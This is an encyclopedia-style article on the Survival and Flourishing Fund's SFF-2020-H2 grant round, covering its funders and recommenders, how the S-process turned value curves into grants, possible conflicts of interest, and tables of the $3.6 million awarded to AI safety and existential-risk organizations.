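# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round of late 2020 (SFF-2020-H2)

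## The fund, its donors and the people who judged the applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran the SFF-2020-H2 grant round in the second half of 2020. Six evaluators recommended $3,605,000 for 21 organizations working on AI safety, human rationality, existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and some broader causes. Three quarters of the money, $2,705,000, came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune from Skype.

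These totals are sums of the 29 grant lines on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results page, *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). SFF calls the evaluators "Recommenders" and the donors "Funders". The round had three Funders: Tallinn, the software developer Jed McCaleb, and SFF itself, which also had some money to give. SFF used a method it calls the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", to turn the Recommenders' numerical judgments into a sum for each applicant.

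### What SFF is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself on its website as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications and organizes their evaluation so that donors can decide where to give. Volunteers ran it in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) now tells applicants that it is not a grantmaking entity; it publishes recommendations, and others pay out the money.

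SFF could be one of its own Funders because it keeps a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A DAF is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants; the money legally belongs to the charity, which normally follows the donor's advice. Grants with "SFF" in the source column came from SFF's DAF, while those with "Jaan Tallinn" came from Tallinn's money, which SFF only helped to direct.

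Recipients did not always distinguish the fund from its donors. The largest grant of the round went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at UC Berkeley. On December 20, 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that SFF had donated $799,000 to it. SFF lists the grant as $779,000, with Tallinn as the source.

SFF's own money also came originally from Tallinn. Before 2019 he gave to organizations partly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides free services to university groups working on existential risk. The mathematician Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand this grantmaking to other teams and that Critch would oversee the change, in a statement shared by Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*.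 SFF started that year with about $2 million from BERI, which came from Tallinn's donations. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-process.

SFF's eight lines in the round add up to $650,000. If all of that came out of the BERI grant, Tallinn was the original donor of about 93% of the round, and McCaleb gave the rest, $250,000. SFF may have had other income by then, so 93% is an upper limit, but the sums fit a starting grant that was running out. SFF's lines in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) come to $920,000, which together with the $650,000 makes $1.57 million before counting any other round. By the first half of 2021, SFF was no longer a Funder.

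### Tallinn and McCaleb

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and later used similar technology to help build Skype. He invested his Skype money in technology startups, including the London AI company DeepMind. Kahn (2020) traces Tallinn's fear of superhuman AI to the DeepMind investment in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. By the time of the round, Tallinn had co-founded two organizations that study such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts. He told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency.

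SFF's call for applications linked to a page of Tallinn's priorities. His first priority was reducing existential risk. In a later exchange about his 2020 giving, a reader asked whether he had lost interest in longevity research, which he had supported through SFF the year before. Tallinn answered that he had always ranked longer human lives below "civilisation's life extension", by which he meant lowering existential risk, but was happy to support both. His priorities did not bind the Recommenders. SFF now says that a Funder's priorities guide the evaluators, who may back applications outside them and sometimes do.

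Tallinn had also pledged publicly, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, to give a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, set at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In 2021, for example, ether's low was $718.11, so the minimum was about $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $22 million that year. If a donor's wealth is mostly in cryptocurrency, this rule ties the size of the promise to that wealth, and using the year's lowest price keeps a brief spike from inflating the minimum.

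Tallinn reported $4.3 million of grants for 2020, "mostly" through SFF's rounds. He put this at about twice his pledged minimum, which was therefore a little over $2 million. If he paid the grants listed under his name in SFF-2020-H2 in full before the year ended, they covered the minimum on their own and made up about 63% of the year's reported total. The round came early in his giving under the pledge, when the amounts were much smaller. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he calculated a minimum of $42 million for 2024, about twenty times the 2020 minimum, and reported $51 million of grants.

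McCaleb's money came from cryptocurrency too. He created the file-sharing network eDonkey2000, launched the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, and co-founded Ripple Labs and later the foundation behind the Stellar payment network, according to the B612 Foundation's *Jed McCaleb & Seemay Chou*. He held a great deal of XRP, Ripple's currency. IQ.wiki's *Jed McCaleb*, which is crowd-written and not a strong source, describes an eight-year sale of those holdings that ended in July 2022, which would mean he was still selling at the time of the round.

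McCaleb had donated to the field before. In January 2014 he gave XRP worth roughly $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. It was then the largest single gift MIRI had received, according to *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (2014). He was newer as an SFF Funder, having taken no part in the 2019-Q4 round. MIRI did well in SFF-2020-H2, but its money came from Tallinn, and none of McCaleb's five grants went to MIRI.

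### Who could apply, and when

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) set a deadline of September 5, 2020. SFF planned to distribute the money in December and expected to give out between $2.5 million and $3 million. The published total was about $600,000 above the top of that range. The announcement mentioned Tallinn as SFF's partner in the round but did not mention McCaleb.

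Only charities could receive money. An applicant needed charity status or a host that had it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls the body that takes in the money the "receiving charity". Hosting made quite small projects eligible. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received its grant through a California charity called Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, and The Roots of Progress, a project about the history of technology and industry, received its grant through the Mercatus Center. SFF warned in its *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) that it might find grants outside the United States and Britain harder to make. It sent individuals without a host to a sister organization.

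On the application form, SFF asked applicants to name a base amount that they were fairly sure they could use over at least a year, and let them add a larger "ambitious" request. Applicants also supplied an organization chart, an anonymized list of salaries, a short budget and a rough figure for their existing funds. SFF asked which funders had turned them down and why, and whether any earlier supporter was now "conspicuously absent". The last question is useful to an evaluator because a donor who has quietly stopped giving may know something that the application leaves out. Applicants had to acknowledge that an offer might differ considerably from their request, and that SFF could show their application materials to any reviewer it enlisted.

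### The Recommenders

Six people served as Recommenders, and two of them, Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, let SFF publish their names. That was fewer than in 2019-Q4, when five of the six Recommenders were named publicly (Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Critch, Rogstad and Habryka), or in 2021-H1, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists four of six.

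Habryka led the team behind LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI where many people in this field publish. He had also helped SFF find applicants by advertising its previous round on LessWrong in *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th* (Habryka, 2020). He had experience evaluating grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists him as a manager of that fund, which supports similar causes and, unlike SFF, makes grants to individuals.

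Rogstad is a software engineer. According to his biography on SFF's website, his work has included leading the development of a cryptocurrency exchange at CoinList, after working at a startup that CoinList bought. He also co-founded Arbital, a platform for sharing knowledge that its founders built partly to improve reasoning about existential risk. The biography does not date these jobs, so it does not show which of them he held in late 2020.

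The other four Recommenders asked to stay anonymous. SFF lets Recommenders share their own evaluations if they protect colleagues who want anonymity. It asks readers not to work out identities from these documents, calling this disrespectful to people who volunteered on those terms.

### Ties between the people and the recipients

Several people connected to SFF had helped build, or worked at, organizations that the round funded. The table lists the closest ties, with amounts totaled across all three Funders.

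| Recipient | Tie | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CHAI | Critch worked there as a research scientist | $779,000 |
| MIRI | Critch was once a research fellow there | $543,000 |
| FLI | Tallinn co-founded it | $370,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Critch co-founded it; it housed Habryka's LessWrong team | $254,000 |
| BERI | Critch co-founded it | $247,000 |

Together these five received $2,193,000, or 61% of the round. SFF listed BERI's $247,000 as general support, but CHAI announced it as funding for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. If CHAI's description is right, work connected with CHAI received a little over $1 million in total.

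Critch set up the fund and helped to design its method. He had been a Recommender in 2019-Q4, but SFF did not name him as one in this round. Habryka, by contrast, judged applications in this round, which gave money to the organization housing his team. Tallinn supplied $347,000 of FLI's $370,000, and it is not unusual for a donor to support a group he helped to start.

None of this shows that a tie influenced a grant. This much overlap is to be expected in a field that was very small when these people entered it. Tallinn recalled in his 2024 overview that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at Oxford, and that he found his collaborators there. The same few people founded the organizations, advised the donors and applied for the money. A good evaluator with no ties might well have picked CHAI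 and MIRI too. But the table covers only people whose names are public, and outsiders cannot check what ties, if any, the four anonymous Recommenders had.

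## How the S-process set the amounts

Each Recommender estimated how much good the next dollar given to each applicant would do, instead of voting on grants. A simulation then allocated the Funders' money according to those estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described this process in a few sentences when it announced the results, but did not include the arithmetic.

*Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives much more detail, but about a later round. He first served as a Recommender in the second half of 2021, according to his *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. Judging by an abstract of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* (2021), SFF described that round in almost the same words as SFF-2020-H2, so the main steps were probably the same. The finer details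 are less certain because SFF was still developing the software.

### The application form

Applicants supplied much of the information a Recommender needed to judge how quickly an organization would run out of good uses for money. The optional "ambitious" request included the base request, so an applicant with a $30,000 base request and looser plans for another $20,000 would write $50,000. Applicants also said how confident they were in each spending plan, preferably in percentages.

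The Survival and Flourishing Fund then asked applicants whether it should still consider a smaller grant if it decided against the full base amount, and how their plans would change. It suggested describing what would happen with half the money. A Recommender could therefore compare three levels of funding for the same organization.

Applicants listed the other donors they were approaching and how likely each was to say yes. This matters because a dollar from SFF does less good if someone else would have given it anyway. SFF also told applicants that if it granted a request in full, it would assume they needed no more SFF money for the same period.

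Applicants could grant any of four optional permissions, which let reviewers reveal that they had applied, share their basic funding request, publish numerical evaluations of the application, or publish written ones. SFF warned that some reviewers might favor applicants who allowed more disclosure, because outsiders could then check the facts. Each reviewer who chose to evaluate an application would give it "one to three numbers", according to the permission for numerical evaluations.

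### A curve for every applicant

Those numbers probably described a marginal value function, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar to an organization. That value normally falls as the organization receives more money, since the first $50,000 may pay for the most important hire and the next $50,000 for something less urgent.

In the 2021 round, Mowshowitz had three settings for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more dollars stop being useful, and how the line bends in between. An earlier participant listed the same three from memory in the EA Forum thread *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, and said that the bend was optional. This fits the "one to three numbers" on the 2020 form, though SFF did not say there what the numbers were.

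Without any bend, the curve is a straight line that falls from v, the value of the first dollar, to zero at L, the last useful dollar. After x dollars, the next one is worth v × (1 − x/L). If an organization's first dollar is worth 6 and its last useful dollar is the 100,000th, the next dollar is worth 3 once it has $50,000.

SFF confirms that the 2020 Recommenders revised their curves as they talked, and Mowshowitz describes how this worked in a round a year later. That later group met several times for hours at a stretch, and the software highlighted where members disagreed most for them to discuss. Members could change their curves until late in the third main meeting. They could also put money into a virtual applicant called "hold", which meant advising the Funders to keep that money for a future round. It is unclear whether the 2020 Recommenders had that option.

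Mowshowitz's first complaint is that these curves reward organizations for asking for a lot. On a straight line, the amount an organization receives before the value of its next dollar falls to a given cutoff is proportional to L. If it persuades Recommenders that it could use twice as much money, it gets twice as much at the same cutoff, even though its first dollar is no more valuable than before. His example is a charity that can use at most $200,000. If a Recommender enters that figure, the charity will receive less, because the last dollars score close to zero. Entering $400,000 would fix the problem, but the Recommender would have to come up with a use for the extra money.

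Bending the curve helps, but Mowshowitz felt that an extreme bend chosen to hit a particular amount was a hack. The developers planned to let Recommenders draw any falling curve, which would deal with the awkward shapes but would not stop applicants from exaggerating how much they could use or Recommenders from anchoring on a large request.

The same incentive existed in 2020, since it arises wherever a grant depends on a judgment of how much an organization can absorb, and the 2020 form invited a second, larger request. It is less clear whether the straight line was already the default, so the distortion could have been larger or smaller.

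### From curves to dollars

The Funders judged the Recommenders much as the Recommenders judged the applicants. Each Funder specified value functions for deferring to each Recommender, and could adjust them. The EA Forum participant recalled that Funders first read the Recommenders' notes and reviewed recordings of their discussions, then set the same three numbers for each Recommender. A Funder who found one Recommender's reasoning more convincing could let that person direct more money. In Mowshowitz's round, the top Recommender directed about twice as much money as the bottom one, excluding money put on hold.

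Mowshowitz describes the allocation as a series of virtual turns. On each turn, $1,000 goes to whichever applicant a Recommender would most like to fund next, according to that Recommender's curves. Money from other Recommenders counts too, so an applicant that several of them like moves down everyone's curve as it receives more. The turns continue until the money runs out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three Recommenders, A, B and C, direct $30,000 each, and that three organizations, P, Q and Z, have applied. All three Recommenders value the first dollar to P and to Q at 6. A values the first dollar to Z at 10, while B and C value it at 0. Every curve falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000.

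A gives everything to Z, because even after $30,000, the next dollar to Z is worth 7 to A, more than any dollar to P or Q. B and C split their $60,000 evenly between P and Q, so each organization ends up with $30,000.

Averaging the three curves instead gives Z's first dollar a value of only 3.33, so P and Q receive about $44,400 each before Z is worth funding. Z then gets roughly half of the remaining $1,100 or so.

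| Method | P | Q | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns, $30,000 per Recommender | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| One average curve per applicant | about $44,700 | about $44,700 | about $500 |
| Turns, with A cut to $15,000 and B and C raised to $37,500 | $37,500 | $37,500 | $15,000 |

This is why the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the process generally favors things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns against reading the results as the group's average opinion. It now calls this approach "hits-based giving", which usually means accepting many failures for a few large successes. Funders can limit this effect by trusting a Recommender less. In the last row of the table, the Funders trust A less and Z's grant falls by half, although nobody's opinion of Z has changed.

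If, in the same example, P makes a larger request and convinces all three Recommenders that it could use up to $200,000, and nothing else changes, B and C will give P $40,000 and Q $20,000. P gains $10,000 at Q's expense, even though the first dollar given to P is no more valuable than before.

Unlike averaging, turn-taking also works when the Recommenders use different scales. If A multiplies every number by ten, A's order of preference stays the same and so do the grants. With averaged curves, the same change would raise Z's grant from about $500 to about $44,400, more than A's whole budget. The EA Forum participant thought the task was less onerous than it sounds because evaluators only had to be consistent with themselves.

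However, the simulation doesn't account for how much a Recommender dislikes a grant. The result would be the same whether B and C thought Z was useless or dangerous. Mowshowitz found this alarming, because one enthusiast could fund a project that most of the group considered harmful. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values and making these highly visible to the others. His criticism also applies to 2020, since SFF describes the same preference for individual enthusiasm in that round. People could still talk each other out of a grant. In 2021, for example, several organizations that Recommenders had first wanted to fund got nothing after others called them harmful.

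Recommenders could also try to game the turns. Suppose A likes P even more than Z. A could enter a low value for P, leave B and C to pay for it, and save the whole $30,000 for Z. Habryka raised this problem in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a recent conversation with Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for AI safety software. Habryka said that Funders should decide last so that they can look for such behavior and withhold money from anyone who does it. Mowshowitz thought that his colleagues in 2021 had played fair, even though chances to be strategic were "abundant".

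Once the curves exist, anyone with access to them can simulate the result of a different budget or different trust in the Recommenders, which is why the name includes "simulation". For example, SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The Topos Institute, one of the groups funded in 2020, would have received another $70,000 with the extra $5 million, or another $260,000 with the extra $15 million. A Funder in 2020 could make the same kind of comparison before committing any money.

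### Final adjustments and the veto

In 2020, SFF allowed the Funders to make "some final adjustments" to the simulation's results before they settled on their intended amounts. SFF published only the adjusted figures, so they do not show whether a Funder changed a given grant from the amount the simulation produced. Funders could also talk to Recommenders outside the process and use what they learned to make other grants.

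Each Recommender could veto the round's public endorsement of any grant. The Funder could still make a vetoed grant, but SFF would leave it off the published list of recommendations, so the list may omit some of the more controversial grants. SFF promised to eventually show all the grants it made itself on its homepage, endorsed or not. It made no such promise for grants from Tallinn or McCaleb, so a vetoed grant from either of them was more likely to remain unpublished. SFF also said that it might add grants to the list later as details became clear, and that some listed grants might fall through for practical reasons.

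In 2021, Mowshowitz and his colleagues noticed that if a Recommender can veto a listing and does not, people may take that as approval. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to veto one organization that got money, and perhaps two others if they had come closer to getting it. The group agreed unanimously to give up the veto so that the list could be complete. According to an abstract of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* (2022), the following round's list also included controversial grants that some Recommenders publicly disendorsed. In 2020 the older rule still held, so a listing meant only that none of the six Recommenders had objected strongly enough to use a veto.

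### Conflicts of interest and well-connected applicants

In 2021 the Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could not give the organization money and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, where he had close friends, and from the Median Foundation. He believed Lightcone received a decent amount less as a result. Other Recommenders could still fund either group, and because one enthusiastic Recommender is enough for an organization to get money, losing a potential supporter often matters less than it would in a vote.

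SFF's 2020 announcement does not mention conflicts of interest. The EA Forum participant recalled disclosure and conflict-of-interest policies but did not say which rounds had them. If the 2021 rule was already in force, Habryka could not have directed money to CFAR, which hosted his team. It is not known whether he recused himself.

Formal recusal would not remove the wider advantage of being known. Mowshowitz thought that applicants did better if they fitted a familiar category of good work, had a clear story about their impact, and knew people whom the Recommenders trusted. He attributed much of this to the Recommenders being busy and having many applications to assess, which led them to rely on impressions they already had. Some six- and seven-figure grants rested on very little investigation. He wanted SFF to pay assistants to look into every applicant first, and a commenter on LessWrong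 replied that they had been hoping volunteer-run funds would try this. Most of the other replies were about particular organizations and his broader quarrel with effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

Some direct evidence suggests that this criticism also fits 2020. SFF's application form had space for up to three links that applicants thought would be "legibly impressive" to its advisors. Volunteers ran the fund, and the field was even smaller then. But part of the criticism depends on how much money was available. In 2021 the Recommenders had $9.6 million to allocate, and Mowshowitz thought that any one of them, given all of it, would have returned a substantial part, so an applicant mostly needed to meet a minimum standard. The 2020 round had much less to give, so its Recommenders probably had to turn down more applications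 they liked.

### What changed before and after the round

The S-process had changed very little since 2019-Q4. SFF's announcement of that round already describes marginal curves, Funders who give Recommenders different weights, final adjustments and the veto. For the round in between, a machine-written abstract of SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* describes the same curves and adjustments and includes McCaleb among the Funders.

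Most of the apparent differences from 2019 are in the wording. SFF changed "marginal utility functions" to "marginal value functions" in the second half of 2020, but it still used "marginal utility" elsewhere in the same announcement and had gone back to "utility" by 2024. SFF also wrote for the first time that Recommenders adjusted their curves through discussion. They almost certainly did so before, because SFF had referred in 2019 to the "initial and final versions" of each Recommender's inputs.

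Every grant in 2019-Q4 was a multiple of $10,000, while the 2020-H2 amounts are multiples of $1,000. The simulation may have moved from $10,000 steps to the $1,000 steps that Mowshowitz saw a year later, or SFF may have rounded less.

SFF made larger changes later. It added speculation grants, which let selected individuals fund urgent applications between rounds. By February 2025, about 40 people had a combined budget of roughly $20 million for these grants, according to SFF's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) introduces separate Freedom and Fairness tracks, each with its own three Recommenders, alongside a main track of six. It also introduces an artificial Recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, much like the second row of the table above. The artificial Recommender directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million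 recommended that year, which set aside a small share for projects with broad but mild support. SFF later added matching pledges.

Habryka told Chen that he had "built the S-process" in collaboration with SFF. He is proud of the method but thinks the fund has become risk-averse. He objects to a recent rule that permanently bars applicants who appear to advocate violence, even in a fictional character's joke. He also objects to SFF's decision to block speculation grants to advocacy organizations, which he said held up money for about 25 groups. He was planning a competing system at the time, so he had a reason to dwell on SFF's faults, but he also knows the process unusually well.

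Neither complaint applies to 2020, when SFF had no speculation grants and had not yet adopted the rule about violence. His complaint that applicants must enter their answers in several places fits 2020 better, since applicants already had to complete a long document as well as the online form. He also calls it "insane" that SFF wants every Recommender to read every application. The 2020 form refers to evaluations from each reviewer "who chooses to evaluate that application", so Recommenders in that round seem to have had more freedom to skip applications they could not judge.

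## Who received money, and how much

The simulation and the Funders' final adjustments produced 29 grants to 21 organizations. Each amount below is the total of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for that recipient.

| Organization | Work at the time | Tallinn | SFF | McCaleb | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Research at UC Berkeley on making AI provably beneficial | $779,000 | – | – | $779,000 |
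| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Mathematical research on aligning very capable AI | $543,000 | – | – | $543,000 |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Outreach and policy work on AI, nuclear weapons and other large risks | $347,000 | $23,000 | – | $370,000 |
| Topos Institute | Applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together | $151,000 | – | $144,000 | $295,000 |
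| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on reasoning and decision-making | $19,000 | $212,000 | $23,000 | $254,000 |
| Research Scholars Programme, Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Posts for early-career researchers at Oxford | $30,000 | $218,000 | – | $248,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Free services for university research groups | $247,000 | – | – | $247,000 |
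| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Think tank on threats to civilization | $209,000 | – | – | $209,000 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) | Teaching and student research on existential risk | $69,000 | – | $56,000 | $125,000 |
| Median Group | Independent research on AI timelines and catastrophic risk | $98,000 | – | – | $98,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | Computer models of competition between AI developers | $74,000 | – | – | $74,000 |
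| Center for Innovative Governance Research | Research and advice on charter cities, new cities with their own rules | – | $58,000 | – | $58,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Research on how to do the most good, including animal welfare | $57,000 | – | – | $57,000 |
| The Center for Election Science | Campaigns for approval voting, where voters may back several candidates | – | $44,000 | – | $44,000 |
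| RadicalxChange Foundation | New designs for markets and voting | $26,000 | – | $13,000 | $39,000 |
| The Future Society | AI policy and governance | – | $37,000 | – | $37,000 |
| Generation Pledge | Persuading heirs to give away part of their inheritance | – | $37,000 | – | $37,000 |
| The Roots of Progress | Writing on the history of technology and industry | $21,000 | – | $14,000 | $35,000 |
| Center for Applied Utilitarianism | Applied utilitarian ethics, to judge by its name | – | $21,000 | – | $21,000 |
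| AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics and Society | Annual academic conference | $20,000 | – | – | $20,000 |
| Effective Thesis | Helping students choose useful thesis topics | $15,000 | – | – | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,705,000** | **$650,000** | **$250,000** | **$3,605,000** |

Tallinn supplied 75% of the money, SFF 18% and McCaleb 7%. CHAI, MIRI, FLI and the Topos Institute together received $1,987,000, or 55% of the round. The first eight organizations in the table received 82%. The ten smallest totals add up to $363,000, less than half of CHAI's grant.

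### Which Funder paid for what

Seven organizations had more than one Funder, and only CFAR had all three. Tallinn was the only Funder of nine organizations, including CHAI and MIRI, and SFF was the only Funder of five, all of which received small grants.

All five of McCaleb's grants went to organizations that Tallinn also supported. He gave 58% of his money to Topos, which was almost as much as Tallinn gave it, though Tallinn's budget was more than ten times as large. SFF gave two thirds of its money to CFAR and the FHI program.

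The three Funders used the same Recommenders' curves, so these differences must come from how much each Funder trusted each Recommender, from the final adjustments, or from an agreement about who would pay for what. SFF published nothing showing which. A Funder giving nothing to an organization is therefore weak evidence of what that Funder thought of it. Tallinn may have left the Center for Election Science to SFF because he rated it low, or because SFF was already funding it.

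### The money by field

The next table puts all of an organization's money under its main line of work, or under the nearest field if none fits well.

| Field | Organizations | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety | CHAI, MIRI, Topos | $1,617,000 | 45% |
| Existential-risk research and support | FLI, FHI program, BERI, GCRI, SERI, Median Group, Modeling Cooperation | $1,371,000 | 38% |
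| Rationality | CFAR | $254,000 | 7% |
| Governance and voting | Center for Innovative Governance Research, Center for Election Science, RadicalxChange, The Future Society, AI ethics conference | $198,000 | 5% |
| Effective-altruism projects | Rethink Priorities, Generation Pledge, Center for Applied Utilitarianism, Effective Thesis | $130,000 | 4% |
| Progress studies | The Roots of Progress | $35,000 | 1% |

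Topos is the hardest grantee to classify. Its mathematics may help people understand complex systems, including AI, but it was not mainly an AI safety group. Without Topos, the total for technical AI safety falls to $1,322,000, or 37%. BERI supported existential-risk research in general, but its grant seems to have been for engineers at CHAI. Counting both BERI and Topos as technical AI safety raises the total to $1,864,000, or 52%.

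Either way, the first two fields together took 83% of the round, and they covered quite different kinds of work. CHAI researchers were studying how an AI system could work out what people want. Rohin Shah, for example, had just published a dissertation on extracting people's preferences from the state of the world, according to the December 2020 edition of *EA Organization Updates*. The Future of Life Institute was running a podcast that had about 300,000 listens in 2020, and had organized an open letter supporting the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. GCRI had surveyed 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to the January 2021 edition of *EA Organization Updates* (Gertler, 2021).

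### Compared with the rounds before and after

The round was about twice the size of the one before it, and the next round was 2.7 times as large as this one. The totals behind these comparisons are also sums of published line items, taken from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for 2019-Q4 and its current list of all rounds. Each named project counts as a separate recipient.

| Round | Recipients | Tallinn | SFF | McCaleb | Total |
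| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019-Q4 | 20 | $1,090,000 | $920,000 | – | $2,010,000 |
| 2020-H1 | 14 | $920,000 | $650,000 | $250,000 | $1,820,000 |
| 2020-H2 | 21 | $2,705,000 | $650,000 | $250,000 | $3,605,000 |
| 2021-H1 | 27 | $9,513,000 | – | $243,000 | $9,756,000 |

SFF and McCaleb each gave exactly as much in the second round of 2020 as in the first, so all of the growth came from Tallinn, who almost tripled his contribution. The repeated sums look like fixed budgets. McCaleb stayed close to $250,000 in the first half of 2021 and gave exactly that amount in the second half, in a single grant.

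Tallinn's growth also helps explain why the round exceeded the $3 million top of its forecast by 20%. Without McCaleb's $250,000, it would still have exceeded it by 12%. The previous round also went about 20% over. Its call for applications, *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March*, gave a range of $0.8 million to $1.5 million, and the Funders granted $1.82 million. SFF's forecasts have stayed low since then, and for its 2026 main round it expected at most $28 million and ended up with $63.64 million.

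This seems to have been the last round to which SFF contributed its own money, since none of the next three includes any. The $650,000 may not have been the last of the BERI grant. SFF's grants over its first four rounds, starting with $880,000 in the third quarter of 2019, add up to $3.1 million, about $1.1 million more than the roughly $2 million it started with from BERI. Unless many of those grants fell through, SFF had received other money by the end of 2020, perhaps from Tallinn again.

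Eleven of the 21 recipients had appeared in earlier rounds. They were MIRI, FLI, Topos, CFAR, GCRI, Median Group, Modeling Cooperation, the Center for Innovative Governance Research, The Future Society, the AI ethics conference, and The Roots of Progress, which SFF had listed in 2019 under its author's name, Jason Crawford. The other ten were new. BERI counts as new because its one earlier grant was only for its collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The new recipients received $1,612,000, or 45% of the money, and nearly half of that went to CHAI.

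Not all returning organizations shared in the growth. Between the two 2020 rounds, funding for FLI rose from $140,000 to $370,000 and for MIRI from $340,000 to $543,000, while funding for The Future Society fell from $160,000 to $37,000. Three of the largest recipients of the first round (LessWrong, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute) received nothing under their own names in the second. Their earlier grants may still have covered their needs, so this does not necessarily mean the Recommenders thought less of them.

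This round's grant list has no separate line for LessWrong, which matters for Habryka's possible conflict of interest over CFAR. SFF listed LessWrong separately when its Funders backed it in 2019, early 2020 and 2021, so CFAR's $254,000 was probably meant for CFAR's other work, although general support could in principle have gone to either.

Only four of the 21 grantees received money again under their own names in the first half of 2021. CFAR's total rose to $1,207,000 and Generation Pledge's from $37,000 to $291,000, the Center for Innovative Governance Research received $137,000, and GCRI's total fell to $48,000. Some of the others benefited less directly, from the $898,000 Tallinn gave for Critch's work at CHAI and the $842,000 he and McCaleb together gave for BERI's collaborations with FHI and SERI.

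### Loose ends in SFF's lists

SFF's current list has the same 29 entries and amounts as the announcement, so SFF seems not to have added any grants since. Two entries have changed in other ways, and a third was already puzzling in the announcement.

The first change is to the source of the FHI program's $218,000. SFF announced itself as the source, but now lists the source as "SAF" rather than "SFF DAF", which it lists for its seven other grants. "SAF" could be a typing error or another account, since SFF says it occasionally processes grants through other donor-advised funds. It is unlikely to mean a fourth Funder. SFF's grants total $432,000 without the $218,000 and exactly $650,000 with it, the same as in the previous round.

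SFF also changed the receiving charity for the Center for Applied Utilitarianism from the Centre for Effective Altruism to "N/A". Effective Thesis had "N/A" in that column from the beginning. "N/A" may mean that the grant was never paid, or that SFF never recorded the host charity. The two grants add up to $36,000, 1% of the round, so leaving them out would barely change the totals.

SFF marked both grants to Topos, $295,000 in all, as "Conditional support", while every other grant in the round was for general support. Neither SFF nor Topos seems to have published the condition, but Topos probably met it. The Topos Institute's *Supporters* page names both Tallinn and McCaleb as major donors. Tallinn funded Topos in several rounds, but SFF's lists from 2019 to the first half of 2022 show only this round's grant from McCaleb, so his listing as a donor suggests that the grant was paid. He could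 also have given separately. Tallinn's next grant to Topos, $450,000 in the second half of 2021, was for general support.

### Whether the money arrived

Three recipients publicly reported their grants, which total $1,235,000, about a third of the round. SFF's list alone does not prove that a grant was paid.

GCRI's account agrees most clearly with SFF's. In its *January Newsletter* (2021), GCRI announced $209,000 from Tallinn through SFF for general support, which matches SFF's entry in every respect. The $60,000 and $140,000 that GCRI reported from earlier rounds also match.

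BERI also received the right amount. *EA Organization Updates* describes the grant as support for BERI's machine learning research engineers at CHAI. This supports CHAI's account of the grant's purpose over SFF's. Including BERI's grant, 28% of the round's money went to work at CHAI.

SFF and CHAI give figures for CHAI's own grant that differ by $20,000. SFF's is probably right, because the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* page puts CHAI's total from SFF at "nearly $780,000" as of June 2022, although whoever wrote the page may have copied SFF's list. CHAI also thanked Ben Hoskin for a gift of exactly $20,000 at around the same time, and may have added that gift to the SFF grant by mistake, or mistyped a digit.

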